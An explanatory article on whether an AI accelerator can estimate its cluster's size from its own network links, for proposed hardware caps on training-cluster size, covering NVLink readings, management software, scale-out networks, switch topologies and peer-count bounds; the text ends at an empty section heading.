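# Inferring cluster size from an AI accelerator's network links

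## Accelerators, links and four meanings of cluster size

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, especially the multiplication of large matrices. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), and people in the field often call any accelerator a "chip". A single chip would take too long to train a large language model, so companies connect thousands of them with cables and switches to form a cluster. The size of the cluster largely determines how large a model its owner can train.

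That dependence interests people who want to govern AI. Since 2023, several groups have proposed accelerators that would enforce a limit on cluster size. Each chip would estimate the size of its cluster from its own network links, and would refuse fast communication with more than a set number of peers (other accelerators it exchanges data with). Whether such a rule can work depends on how much information a chip's links provide and on what "cluster size" means, because the phrase can stand for four different numbers.

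### Why training needs many chips

A language model consists largely of parameters, numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and predicts each token from those before it. Software compares the predictions with the real text and computes a gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each parameter would change the error. An optimiser then shifts each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. A batch typically holds between one and ten million tokens, according to *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the network traffic that training produces.

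Their own measurements show how slow training on one chip would be. A single Nvidia L40S processed about 105,000 tokens per second on GPT-2, a small 2019 model with about 124 million parameters. A model ten times as large would run at roughly a tenth of that speed and take more than three years to process a trillion tokens. Memory is also a limit. At two bytes each, 100 billion parameters occupy 200 GB, and gradients, optimiser state and intermediate results often raise the total to four to ten times that. Nvidia lists 288 GB of memory for its current Rubin GPU, so a model of that size needs three to seven of them just to fit in memory during training.

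In *data parallelism*, one of several ways to divide the work, every chip holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. Each chip computes a gradient from only its share, but all the copies must make the same update to stay identical. The chips therefore combine their gradients with an all-reduce. In this operation, the chips start with equally long lists of numbers, and each finishes with the entry-by-entry sum of all the lists. The crudest method is for each chip to send its whole list to every other chip, which overloads the network as the group grows. A common alternative arranges the chips in a ring. They pass pieces of the lists around it, adding as they go, and then pass the finished sums around once more. Each chip sends to one neighbour and receives from the other, however many chips are in the ring.

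*Pipeline parallelism* cuts the model between its layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so each of eight chips could take twelve. Each chip passes its results to the chip with the next layers and gets gradients back from it, so a chip needs to exchange data only with the chips that hold adjacent layers.

*Tensor parallelism* splits individual layers across chips. Each chip computes part of the same matrix multiplication, and the chips combine the parts with an all-reduce, typically twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. This method needs by far the most bandwidth. In the tutorial's eight-chip example, tensor parallelism requires an all-reduce of about 50 MB every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass. Data parallelism, for the same model, requires one of 256 MB per training step, and a step lasts about 0.6 seconds at the speed measured on one chip. Tensor parallelism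 therefore has about eighty times as much data to combine per second of computing, so a bandwidth limit would slow it long before it slowed data parallelism.

Large runs combine these methods with others. Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, ran a model with two trillion parameters as one job on 12,288 Nvidia chips. Their model contains many specialised sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. *Expert parallelism* spreads the experts over different chips, so tokens must move between chips. Each chip also stores only slices of some parameters and collects the missing slices from other chips just before using them. Fan and colleagues keep the token traffic inside groups of 64 chips that share a very fast network, and send the slices of expert parameters over a slower one. Most large training runs similarly put the heaviest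 traffic on the shortest wires.

### Three networks and their speeds

The fastest of these networks is the scale-up network, which joins the accelerators in one server, rack or pod (a group of chips that can communicate at full speed). Nvidia's version is NVLink, which uses switches to let any of the 72 GPUs in one of the company's current racks exchange data with any other. The scale-out network joins servers and racks across a data centre using InfiniBand or Ethernet, and chips connect to it through network cards. Operators have also begun to connect buildings and regions with long-distance fibre.

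Network engineers measure speed in bits per second and chip makers in bytes per second, so comparing the links means dividing Gbit/s by eight to get GB/s. A network card rated at 800 Gbit/s moves 100 GB/s. Nvidia's NVLink figures add the two directions together, so they are twice the one-way rate. Its NVLink page lists 1,800 GB/s per GPU for the Blackwell generation, while Fan and colleagues give the one-way rate of 900 GB/s for their Blackwell-generation hardware. For Rubin, the NVLink page still lists an earlier figure of 3,600 GB/s, but the specification of the finished rack lists 3,000 GB/s, so 1,500 GB/s in each direction is the safer figure.

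Scale-out networks are seven to nine times slower. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes an Ethernet network with 800 Gbit/s (100 GB/s) between GPUs, and Fan and colleagues had the same rate between their racks. Rubin's network card doubles this to 1.6 Tbit/s (200 GB/s) per GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. But scale-out networks can connect many more GPUs. Microsoft's design can place hundreds of thousands on a single network with only two tiers of switches.

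Bandwidth between sites is harder to express per chip because many chips share the links. *Building Prometheus* (Meta, 2026) gives 16 to 48 petabits per second between a pair of Meta's regions, or two to six million GB/s. If 100,000 chips sent data across at once, each would get 20 to 60 GB/s. Bandwidth out of a building is also lower than bandwidth inside it, typically by a factor of about 4.5. Even so, fast communication is no longer confined to a single building, and Meta uses "cluster" for the whole of Prometheus, which spans several data centre buildings.

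### Four counts under one name

Suppose a hall contains 10,000 chips in racks of 72, about 139 racks, and one scale-out network joins them all. A company is training a model on 1,000 of the chips, which fill fourteen racks or nearly so. For any one chip in that job, "cluster size" could be any of these:

| Quantity | In the example | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct neighbours: the devices at the far end of the chip's own links | Switches, a host processor and a network card, but no accelerators | Rewiring this particular chip |
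| Chips in the scale-up network | 72 | A different design of rack |
| Chips reachable through any fast network | 10,000 | A new cable or switch elsewhere in the hall |
| Chips working on one job | 1,000 | Starting a different program |

The row for direct neighbours is unusual because a rule that counted only the accelerators wired directly to a chip could give zero even in a hall of 10,000. A Blackwell GPU has up to 18 NVLink connections, but in a 72-chip rack each one goes to a switch rather than to another GPU.

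These numbers can also change independently. If the company's job ends and another starts on 8,000 chips, the job size grows eightfold with no change to the cabling. If a contractor runs fibre to a second hall of the same size, the number of reachable chips doubles but the job size stays the same. A job can even use more chips than the high-speed network connects, provided the software tolerates slow links between the job's parts. Running one job across distant sites is already a commercial aim. Microsoft's Alistair Speirs describes "a network of sites supporting that one job" in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*.

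For someone worried about very large training runs, the number of chips in a job matters most, since it comes closest to the computing power that goes into one model. The number of reachable chips matters because it indicates how large a job the owner could start without changing the hardware. Nvidia or another manufacturer chooses the size of the scale-up network years ahead as a product decision, and that size is a rather weak guide to either number.

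### A legal definition

US Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023 and printed in the Federal Register (2023), told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. Until the Secretary defined the technical conditions, an interim definition covered any set of machines that was "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the statutory notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The definition is still a useful example because it tries to put the idea of a cluster into numbers.

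The best chips of 2023 performed roughly 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic then usual for training. At that rate, the order's capacity threshold of 10^20 operations per second corresponded to 100,000 chips, and the hall in the example would have reached only a tenth of it. NVIDIA rates its newer Rubin GPU at 4 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 17.5 × 10^15 in the 8-bit formats that training can also use. The threshold therefore corresponds to 25,000 Rubin GPUs in 16-bit arithmetic, but about 5,700 in 8-bit. Because the order does not specify a number format, a hall of 10,000 Rubin GPUs could fall below or above the threshold, depending on which format is used to count its capacity.

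Any modern AI data centre meets the speed condition. The threshold of 100 Gbit/s is 12.5 GB/s, an eighth of what Microsoft's scale-out network provides to each GPU. But the condition requires speeds "over" 100 Gbit/s, so it excludes a network whose links run at exactly that speed, which is a standard one for Ethernet. The definition also has no rule for a server that uses several such links in parallel.

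The word "transitively" makes the definition depend on the whole network, which no single device in it observes, so a chip cannot easily apply the definition by itself. If machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster although no cable joins them. The cluster is what graph theory calls a connected component. It can be found by starting from any machine and following every link faster than 100 Gbit/s, then every such link from the machines and switches reached, until no new ones turn up. For example, a data centre might have two separate halls of 50,000 chips, each chip capable of 10^15 operations per second. Each hall has half the capacity in the definition, but one fast link between them would create a single cluster that meets it. A chip at the far end of either hall would still have the same neighbours and the same link speeds as before.

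Because the order requires a cluster to be in a single data centre, Microsoft's sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta would count as two clusters, even while they worked on one model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses a looser definition, in which a cluster is any amount of computing power that can be viewed as a single system, wherever its parts are. This definition treats the two sites as one cluster but doesn't specify anything an engineer could measure.

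### Why the limit might sit in the chip

An owner can easily answer the order's question from the wiring plan, so the order relied on reports of each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Reports on how customers use the hardware would reveal more, but Sastry and colleagues warn that they could expose personal data and trade secrets. Disclosure is harder still between rival states. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the parties to an agreement may have nobody they all trust with a close view of their AI programmes.

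A limit inside the chip avoids much of this. Sastry and colleagues sketch one in which a chip communicates at full speed with a pre-authorised number of other chips and far more slowly with everything else. They call this kind of hardware enforcement highly speculative and leave open how slow the outside connection should be. Later proposals develop the idea under the name Fixed Set. Such a limit is attractive because it stays with the chip wherever it goes and whoever buys it, and because the chip need not report its use to anyone.

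## Reading what a chip's own links report

A limit built into a chip has to start from something the chip can read. An accelerator measures some of what it reports about its links: whether a link is up, how fast it runs, and how much data has crossed it. The rest is labels that software elsewhere has written into the chip. The difference matters for a cap on cluster size because the owner of the chips usually runs that software and would have a motive to make a large cluster look small.

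The firmware, which runs on the accelerator itself, is the code closest to the links. The host, one step further away, is the computer that contains the accelerator and has its own processor and operating system. On Nvidia hardware, the host reads the GPU through a library called NVML, usually using a command-line tool called nvidia-smi. A real limit on cluster size would have to use readings taken in firmware, because the owner controls the host and can change what its programs print. Still, the documentation for NVML and nvidia-smi is a good public guide to what the hardware makes available.

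### What NVLink hardware measures

NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* lists a function that returns whether a given NVLink connection is active. Another returns the type of device at the far end, such as a GPU or a switch. A third returns that device's PCI details, the address and model codes that a host uses to identify hardware.

In some servers, links run directly from one GPU to another, so counting the GPUs linked to the one being read gives a minimum size for the cluster. In others, such as Nvidia's larger data-centre systems, the links end at switches, and an active link shows only that the switch serves at least the GPU being read.

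Each link also has traffic counters. For Rubin, the 2026 generation, NVML returns a short history of two raw counts per link, flits sent and flits received, sampled about every 100 milliseconds. A flit is a small fixed-size piece of data. These counts come from hardware, so they are harder to falsify than a label, but they don't include destinations. A terabyte sent to one peer and a terabyte spread over 71 peers produce the same total, so any estimate of the number of peers would have to come from patterns in the traffic over time.

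### Labels from the fabric manager

Much of the other information about NVLink comes from Nvidia's management software. The main program, Fabric Manager, sets up routing on the GPUs and monitors the links for faults, according to its documentation. Since the Blackwell generation, a second program, which Nvidia adapted from its InfiniBand switch software, fills in the routing tables of the NVLink switches.

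After a GPU completes a handshake with Fabric Manager, it can report two identifiers. In the nvidia-smi manual, NVIDIA defines the *cluster UUID* as the identifier of the multi-node NVLink network that the GPU belongs to, where a node is one host with its GPUs. The *clique ID* identifies a set of GPUs that can communicate with one another over NVLink. In a single-node system, the cluster UUID is zero and the clique ID is not valid. According to NVIDIA, job schedulers, which decide which GPUs run which job, rely on system-level identifiers of this kind because they do not work with switches and cables directly.

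NVIDIA's (2025) guide to its 72-GPU Blackwell racks explains that the clique ID is the number of a partition, a group of GPUs that the switches and GPU routing tables isolate from the rest of the rack. By default all 72 GPUs form one partition, but an administrator can create others, as NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management* also describes. Setting one up takes a few seconds. The GPU in the guide's example reports clique 32766, the number of the default partition. The clique ID doesn't indicate how many GPUs the partition contains, so a GPU would report a single ID of this kind whether its partition had 72 members or two.

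Administrators can look up the GPU count. The management software lists every GPU with its position, health and partition, and the switches' command line prints the number of GPUs in each partition. According to the guide, tenants (the people or schedulers that run jobs on the rack) get only nvidia-smi and NVML.

A GPU's own report can also be out of date. After an administrator removes a GPU from a partition, the GPU still reports a completed handshake and a successful status, which the guide marks as "stale". The cluster UUID doesn't necessarily describe the hardware. The guide lists a state in which the management software is waiting for the user to supply the UUID and the topology.

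In 2026 NVIDIA replaced the single clique ID with a list. The new format, described on NVIDIA's reference page *nvmlGpuFabricInfo_v4_t*, allows up to 64 entries, each with a type and an identifier. According to NVIDIA's *Fabric definitions*, the types separate ordinary one-to-one access from multicast, in which one transfer goes to many GPUs. The length of the list doesn't show the number of peers, since a GPU with three entries might have two peers or 71. The same page defines warnings for a wrong chassis serial number, too few NVLinks or a missing partition. A rule could use these warnings to detect a changed setup if it had a trustworthy record of the original one.

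GPUs in these racks also report their chassis serial number, their slot, and their position within the slot. The serial number comes from a small memory chip on the cable cartridge at the back of the rack, so someone who replaced the cartridge or rewrote the chip could change it. A high slot number is evidence of a large chassis, but not of a full one. NVIDIA advertises that its Rubin generation can run with a partly populated rack. GPUs also report an identifier that NVIDIA's *nvmlPlatformInfo_v2_t* calls an InfiniBand GUID, but nvidia-smi appears to print the same value as "GPU Fabric GUID", an identifier for the GPU on the NVLink network. It does not show that the GPU is connected to an InfiniBand scale-out network.

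### What the host finds over PCIe

PCI Express (PCIe) is the general-purpose connection between a host and its devices, including GPUs, network cards and storage. When the host starts, it searches the PCIe connections, gives each device an address and reads its model codes, a process called enumeration. The GPU takes no part in the search, but it can report the generation and width of its own PCIe link and, according to NVIDIA, the data rate in each direction over the past 20 milliseconds.

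The host's list covers only one server and needs careful reading. In NVIDIA's examples, the host finds eight GPUs and four NVLink switches in an H100 server. In the newer B200 server, it finds eight GPUs, no NVLink switches, and four entries for InfiniBand controllers. Those entries belong to a bridge through which the host manages the NVLink switches. The bridge uses the same hardware as an ordinary ConnectX-7 network card, and only product data written at the factory distinguishes them. A program that counted network cards by model would therefore count the bridge as a connection out of the server.

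The list gives a fairly reliable minimum, since a cluster has at least eight GPUs if eight respond. But the operator can shorten the list by running jobs in a virtual machine that has access to only some of the devices. In some systems, such as Nvidia's integrated modules, the main path between GPU and host is a separate chip-to-chip link rather than PCIe, so the PCIe data rate is a poor measure of how much data leaves the GPU.

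### InfiniBand and Ethernet

The scale-out network has its own identifiers, most of them in the network card. Every InfiniBand port has a GUID, a 64-bit identifier from the manufacturer, and a LID, a 16-bit local address assigned by a program called the subnet manager. The host can read both, along with the link speed and the subnet manager's address. None of these values gives the size of the network. The subnet manager can assign LIDs in any order, so a port with LID 9,000 could be on a network with far fewer than 9,000 ports. The address format limits one subnet to 49,151 ordinary addresses, but an operator can join several subnets.

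The subnet manager builds a full map of its subnet by sending queries from its own port through every switch it finds. Within one subnet, this is the search that the word "transitively" in the 2023 executive order calls for. The map shows network cards and switches but not accelerators, so counting chips requires knowing how many accelerators use each card and leaving out the cards in storage servers.

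NVLink connections are also missing from this map. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* lists the NVLink network and the InfiniBand compute network as separate physical systems in DGX SuperPOD, the company's reference design for large clusters.

Ethernet works without a central manager of this kind. A card has a hardware address and usually an IP address, and the host's administrator can change both. Many devices also run LLDP, a neighbour discovery protocol in which each device announces its name and port to the device at the other end of the cable. Switches normally do not forward these announcements, so the card receives only the name of its own switch. The operator can change that name or turn the protocol off.

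The connections that a network card has open are more useful for counting. Training traffic on both Ethernet and InfiniBand mostly uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network cards copy data directly between the memories of two machines. In the usual mode, software on each side first opens a connection, and each card stores the other's address and connection number. These records are the closest thing to a list of peers that a server holds below the level of the training software.

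The number of entries is still only a minimum for the cluster's size, because a chip in a ring all-reduce exchanges data with just two others. The entries are also network addresses rather than accelerators, and one card can have several addresses, so the number is a valid minimum only if each entry belongs to a different device.

### The gap between the GPU and the network card

In most Nvidia systems, the GPU has no access to that list because a separate component, the network card, handles the scale-out connection. This is still true of the Rubin rack, for which Nvidia lists ConnectX-9 network cards alongside the GPUs.

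Suppose a GPU has to send gradients to another rack. Software sets aside a buffer in the GPU's memory, and the driver makes it accessible over PCIe through an address window called BAR1. NVIDIA explains that the host processor or another company's device can read the GPU's memory directly through this window. The software then gives the network card the buffer's location and the destination. The card sends read requests over PCIe, the GPU returns the data, and the card puts it into packets addressed to a card in the other rack.

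A PCIe read request contains a memory address, a length and the identity of the local device that made the request, but not the data's final destination. The GPU could at best record that the network card in its own server had read a certain amount of memory. That record would be the same whether the data went to the next rack, another city or a storage server. A record of incoming data would also lack its original source, since the network card writes the data into GPU memory as a local transfer.

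Some newer libraries let a program on the GPU put requests directly into the card's queue. The destination may then pass through the GPU, but as ordinary program data, which the firmware would have to find and interpret.

The operator can also avoid direct transfers between the GPU and the network card by copying the data into host memory first. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe routing data through the host processor to get around restrictions on direct links. They expect this to slow training and suggest that adding delay to PCIe could deter it further. From the GPU's side, the transfer would look like a copy to its own host, which also happens whenever a job saves its progress.

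Firmware on the GPU could therefore slow all PCIe traffic, but it could not slow only the traffic bound for a thirteenth or a thousandth peer. That requires a monitor placed where the traffic's destinations are visible, which is one reason Petrie and Aarne consider modifying the network card. They also discuss plugging a separate monitoring device into a spare PCIe slot to read GPU memory, but warn that a sophisticated operator might falsify the readings as they pass through the server. Nvidia's current confidential-computing mode, which protects data on the GPU from the host, also blocks such direct reads by other companies' devices.

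The gap is a design choice, and other accelerators don't have it. Intel's Gaudi 3 has 24 Ethernet ports of 200 Gbit/s each on the accelerator itself. In the standard eight-chip server, 21 of these ports connect each chip directly to its seven neighbours, three per neighbour, and the other three connect to the scale-out network. Because the chip runs the RDMA connections itself, its firmware could in principle read the remote address of every connection, including those that leave the server. A rule for Gaudi could start from seven direct neighbours and a list of outside connections.

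Even so, a Gaudi chip has no map of the network beyond its three outside ports. Intel's software also supports scale-out through ordinary network cards in the host, and a server set up that way has the same gap as one with Nvidia GPUs.

### Two GPUs with eighteen links each

NVLink readings depend little on system size, as two Blackwell GPUs show. One is in an eight-GPU B200 server and the other is in a 72-GPU rack in its default partition.

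| Reading | GPU in the 8-GPU server | GPU in the 72-GPU rack |
|---|---|---|
| Active NVLinks | 18 | 18 |
| Speed of each link, one way | 50 GB/s | 50 GB/s |
| Device at the far end | Switch | Switch |
| Cluster UUID | Zero | Identifier of the rack's NVLink network |
| Clique ID | Not valid | 32766 |
| GPUs that the host lists | 8 | 4 |

The link measurements are identical. The number of GPUs on the host differs, but it is misleading, because the GPU with more peers is on the smaller host. Its rack consists of 18 trays with four GPUs each. Only the fabric manager's labels show that the second GPU's network extends beyond one host, and they don't show how far. If an administrator split the rack into 18 partitions of four GPUs, each GPU would go from 71 NVLink peers to three, but it would still report the same cluster UUID, and its clique ID would just change to another number.

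The wiring to the switches does differ. Each GPU has nine links to each of two switch chips in the server, and one link to each of eighteen in the rack. Firmware that could tell the switch chips apart could use this difference as a clue. However, NVML's function for reading the PCI details of a link's far end is an unreliable way to tell them apart, because the B200 server's switches do not appear as PCIe devices.

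Firmware could learn more by looking up its own product model. NVIDIA states that two B200 boards cannot connect to each other over NVLink, so a GPU on one of these eight-GPU boards has at most seven NVLink peers. (The older A100 boards could connect in pairs to make networks of sixteen GPUs.) The limit of seven is a true upper bound, but it comes from the manufacturer's design rather than from reading the links, and it covers only the scale-up network. Eight-GPU servers can still form clusters of many thousands of chips through their network cards.

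The next generation has the same ambiguity. A Rubin GPU has up to 36 links, twice as many as Blackwell, and NVIDIA again sells NVLink networks of two sizes, the eight-GPU HGX Rubin NVL8 and a 72-GPU rack. A count of 36 links instead of 18 therefore shows that the chip is newer, not that its cluster is larger.

### What management software adds

O'Gara and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about networking equipment. A host can list its own PCIe devices and network interfaces but may lack the topology of the whole cluster, and network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them. This describes the wiring correctly, but a card with open RDMA connections also holds the addresses of the distant devices it communicates with. On InfiniBand, standard diagnostic tools can also send the same kind of query as the subnet manager from an ordinary host,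 if the operator's access settings permit it.

Management software has information about the wider network that a single device lacks. O'Gara and colleagues name three Nvidia examples: UFM, which manages InfiniBand networks; DCGM, which monitors the GPUs of a cluster; and NCCL, the library that carries out all-reduces and similar operations. NCCL is especially relevant because, when a group of GPUs sets up communication, each process passes the library the total number of participants, which is close to the size of the job.

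This software may be the easiest source of evidence for an operator who wants to prove something about a cluster. O'Gara and colleagues doubt that it could constrain an unwilling operator, since they see no clear way to require its use without leaving easy ways to tamper. Nvidia's own programs support this doubt. NCCL's source code is public, so a developer can change it, or can divide one job into several groups that each look small. On eight-GPU servers, Fabric Manager runs as a service on the owner's host and takes most of its settings from a text file. O'Gara and colleagues add that data centres differ in topology and buy equipment from several suppliers, each with its own management tools, so one enforcement method may not fit them all.

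To enforce a cap, the chip needs an upper bound showing that its cluster is no larger than the permitted number. The table below shows whether each signal gives an upper bound on the number of accelerators reachable through any fast network, assuming nobody has altered the reading. None of the signals gives one for the whole cluster.

| Signal | What it shows | Who could alter it | Bound on cluster size |
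|---|---|---|---|
| NVLinks that end at GPUs | Peers wired directly to the chip | Whoever wires or configures the server | From below |
| NVLinks that end at switches | A connection to a scale-up network | Whoever wires or configures the server | None |
| NVLink traffic counters | Data volume per link | Someone who can change GPU firmware | None |
| Cluster UUID and clique ID | Which NVLink network and partition the GPU belongs to | The administrator of the management software | None from one chip; from below if several chips compare theirs |
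| Chassis serial number and slot | The GPU's position in a rack | Someone who moves the GPU or replaces the cable cartridge | None |
| Product model | The largest scale-up network the design allows | The manufacturer, or someone who can change firmware | From above, for the scale-up network only |
| Host's PCIe list | Devices in one server | The host's administrator | From below |
| PCIe data rate | Traffic between the GPU and the rest of its server | Someone who can change GPU firmware | None |
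| InfiniBand GUID and LID | One port and its local address | The network's operator, for the LID | None |
| Ethernet addresses and LLDP | The card and the switch next to it | The administrators of the host and the switch | None |
| Open RDMA connections | Remote addresses the card exchanges data with | The host's administrator | From below, if each address is a different accelerator's |
| Subnet manager's map | All cards and switches in one InfiniBand subnet | The network's operator | From below, once someone matches cards to accelerators; from above for that subnet only |
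| Fabric manager's GPU list | All GPUs in one NVLink network | The rack's administrator | From below; from above for that network only |
| NCCL's participant count | GPUs in one communication group | Whoever writes or runs the job | From below |

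## Counting chips beyond a switch or a neighbour

A chip's designer decides how many links it has, but the number of accelerators reachable through those links depends on switches and cables that an operator can add or rearrange later. Common network layouts follow simple formulas, so it is easy to calculate how much the two numbers can differ.

### Tiers of switches

Large data centres mostly arrange their switches in a *fat tree*. Suppose every switch has 64 ports. One switch can connect 64 endpoints, which are network cards or other devices attached at the bottom of the network. To connect more, the builder adds a second tier of switches. Each bottom switch, or leaf, then uses 32 ports for endpoints and 32 for links to the second tier. Each top-tier switch uses all 64 ports to reach leaves, so the network can have 64 leaves with 32 endpoints each, or 2,048 endpoints. With k ports per switch,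 two tiers can connect k²/2 endpoints and three tiers can connect k³/4. The even split of ports makes the network non-blocking, meaning it has enough capacity for all endpoints to communicate at full speed at once.

Cano, Brinza and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme-Scale Interconnection Networks*, give the general formulas behind this table:

| Tiers of 64-port switches | Endpoints | Switches | Cables from each endpoint |
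|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2,048 | 96 | 1 |
| 3 | 65,536 | 5,120 | 1 |
| 4 | 2,097,152 | 229,376 | 1 |

Only the last column is directly observable from an endpoint. An operator who expands from two tiers to three has to recable the upper switches but leaves the endpoint's cable in place.

Even if a chip could obtain the number of tiers and ports, it could not rely on the table. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper from the AI company DeepSeek, describes a "multi-plane" network that reaches 16,384 endpoints with only two tiers. It consists of eight ordinary two-tier networks, called planes, with 96 switches each, for a total of 768. Each of the eight GPUs in a server connects to a different plane, and traffic crosses between planes inside the servers. A complete map of one plane would therefore include only 2,048 endpoints, an eighth of the cluster.

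Operators also depart from the textbook layout to save money. According to *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), nobody builds a full fat tree for a very large GPU cluster because a fourth tier is too expensive. Operators instead build islands with full bandwidth inside and less between them. In one Meta design for up to 32,000 GPUs, the connection between eight islands had a seventh of the capacity available within each. This practice, called oversubscription, generally means using fewer cables rather than slower ones, so a chip's own link still runs at its full rate. It also raises the limits in the table. If each leaf uses 48 ports for endpoints and 16 for the upper tier, a two-tier network can connect 3,072 endpoints instead of 2,048.

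Cano and colleagues go further and wire two tiers at random, letting messages travel up and down more than once. They simulated such networks with up to 100,000 endpoints. Google's Virgo network already operates at this scale with only two layers, and can join more than 134,000 chips, according to *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). If each of its planes is an ordinary fat tree that reaches every chip, the formula k²/2 means its switches have about 520 ports.

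### Six neighbours at every size

Some accelerators connect directly to one another, without a packet switch. Google arranges its training TPUs in a *3D torus*, a three-dimensional grid in which every line of chips closes into a ring. Each chip has six neighbours, two along each dimension, whether the torus has 64 chips (4 × 4 × 4) or 4,096 (16 × 16 × 16). The larger is the full size of the TPU v4 system, which Google began using in 2020. Chips in the current training pod, which has 9,600 TPU 8t chips, also have six neighbours each.

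*TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes a circuit board with four chips, four links among them and 16 links leading out. Each internal link uses a port on two chips, so the board has 24 ports in use, which confirms the figure of six per chip.

Chips with the same number of links can also form very different networks. TPU 8i, which Google designed mainly for running models, uses a layout called Boardfly for pods of up to 1,152 chips. Google describes each board as a ring of four chips with 16 outside links, which again makes six links per chip. A message needs at most seven hops between chips to cross a Boardfly pod with 1,024 active chips, but it can need 16 in an 8 × 8 × 16 torus, which has the same number of chips. The farthest chip in the torus is halfway round the ring in each dimension, so reaching it takes 4 + 4 + 8 hops.

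A TPU 8t therefore has six direct neighbours in a scale-up network of 9,600 chips. It can reach more than 134,000 chips in one Virgo network through its network cards. Gupta and Mugazambi say Google's software can train on more than a million chips in a single cluster.

### Rewiring with mirrors

An *optical circuit switch* makes direct wiring adjustable. Small mirrors inside it steer light from one fibre into another, and the switch never reads the data. Software can move a mirror to connect a chip's link to a different chip without anyone moving a cable.

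Google builds TPU v4 systems from blocks of 64 chips, with fixed electrical wiring inside each block. Each block has 96 optical links, 16 on each face. The two links at opposite ends of a line of chips go to the same optical switch, so each block connects to 48 switches. If the switches' mirrors join a block's opposite links to each other, every line of four chips becomes a ring, and the block becomes a 64-chip torus. If the mirrors join the links along one dimension to those of a second block, the lines in that dimension become rings of eight, and the torus has 128 chips. Every chip has six active links in both configurations, and the switches can change from one to the other in milliseconds.

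Google varies the number of chips it assigns to each job. On one day in November 2022, according to Jouppi and colleagues, the groups of TPU v4 chips assigned to single jobs ranged from one chip to 3,072. About 29% had fewer than 64 chips and 8% had at least 2,048. The scheduler can build a group from blocks anywhere in the system. The chips in a group can also change during a job. In its coverage of the Hot Chips 2026 conference, ServeTheHome reports that the optical switches in a TPU 8t pod can replace a failed chip with a spare.

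The switches limit the size of such a system. Each block takes two ports on every switch, so Google's TPU v4 switches, with 128 working ports each, allow 64 blocks. The newer pod's 9,600 chips would make 150 blocks of the same size, which would need 300 ports on each switch in the same layout. The limit also depends on how the switches are arranged. In *RailX*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2025) propose placing them in rows and columns, which would let 128-port switches connect 102,400 chips in nodes of 25.

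The pattern of links need not be regular either. In *Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale*, Green, Yuki and Thottethodi (2026) used an optimisation program to find better ways to connect TPU blocks within Google's existing port limits. In simulations where every chip sent data to every other, their networks carried the traffic 1.6 times as fast as the best versions of the torus. Firmware designed to recognise a cluster by the shape of its torus could fail after such an upgrade, even if the operator was not trying to hide anything.

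### What a limit on peers does bound

A cap could apply to peers instead of wires. Suppose firmware allows each chip at most d peers. One hop from a given chip leads to at most d others. Each of those has already used one of its d places on the chip before it, so it leads to at most d − 1 new ones, and the same holds at every later hop. The number of chips within h hops, including the first chip, is therefore at most

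1 + d(1 + (d − 1) + (d − 1)² + … + (d − 1)^(h − 1)).

Network designers call this limit the Moore bound and usually apply it in reverse, to find the shortest routes possible in a network of a given size. If each chip has at most eight peers and can reach every other chip within three hops, the bound is 1 + 8(1 + 7 + 49) = 457 chips.

| Peers allowed per chip | Within 1 hop | Within 3 hops | Within 6 hops |
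|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| 6 | 7 | 187 | 23,437 |
| 8 | 9 | 457 | 156,865 |

These are upper limits, and real networks often reach far fewer chips because different routes lead to the same chip. In a large 3D torus, three hops reach 63 chips rather than 187. But in every row except the first, the bound grows without limit as the number of hops increases. A cap of one peer limits the whole cluster to two chips, which is too few to be useful, but a cap of two already allows a ring of any length.

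The bound would become a real limit if something stopped data after three hops. Internet packets carry a hop counter, and routers discard a packet when its counter runs out. In an all-reduce, however, each chip adds its own numbers to those it has received and sends the result as a new message, so the counter would start again at every chip.

A low cap on peers per chip does add delay. In a ring all-reduce, the amount of data each chip sends barely changes with the length of the ring, but the number of steps grows, and each step adds some delay. A ring of 10,000 chips needs 19,998 steps. Giving each chip two more peers removes most of that delay. If the same chips form a 100 × 100 grid and combine their numbers along rows and columns separately, they need 396 steps.

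Some engineers would connect each chip to few peers even without a cap. In *InfinitePOD*, Shou, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose a scale-up network made only of rings. They put a small optical switch in each transceiver, the module that converts electrical signals to light, so that software can link servers into rings as long as a job needs. Rings don't provide the any-to-any communication that expert parallelism relies on. Shou and colleagues argue that tensor parallelism can replace expert parallelism, because experts rarely receive equal amounts of work and the rest must wait for the busiest. In their simulation of a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, tensor parallelism achieved 31.2% of the chips' peak computing rate. Expert parallelism achieved 31.5% with perfectly balanced experts and 28.8% with an imbalance of 30%.

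That result comes from a simulator in a paper that promotes rings, and large training runs still use expert parallelism. The two-trillion-parameter run described earlier kept its token traffic inside groups of 64 chips, so a cap of eight peers would have forced its owners to reorganise the run but not to use fewer chips.

### Closed groups

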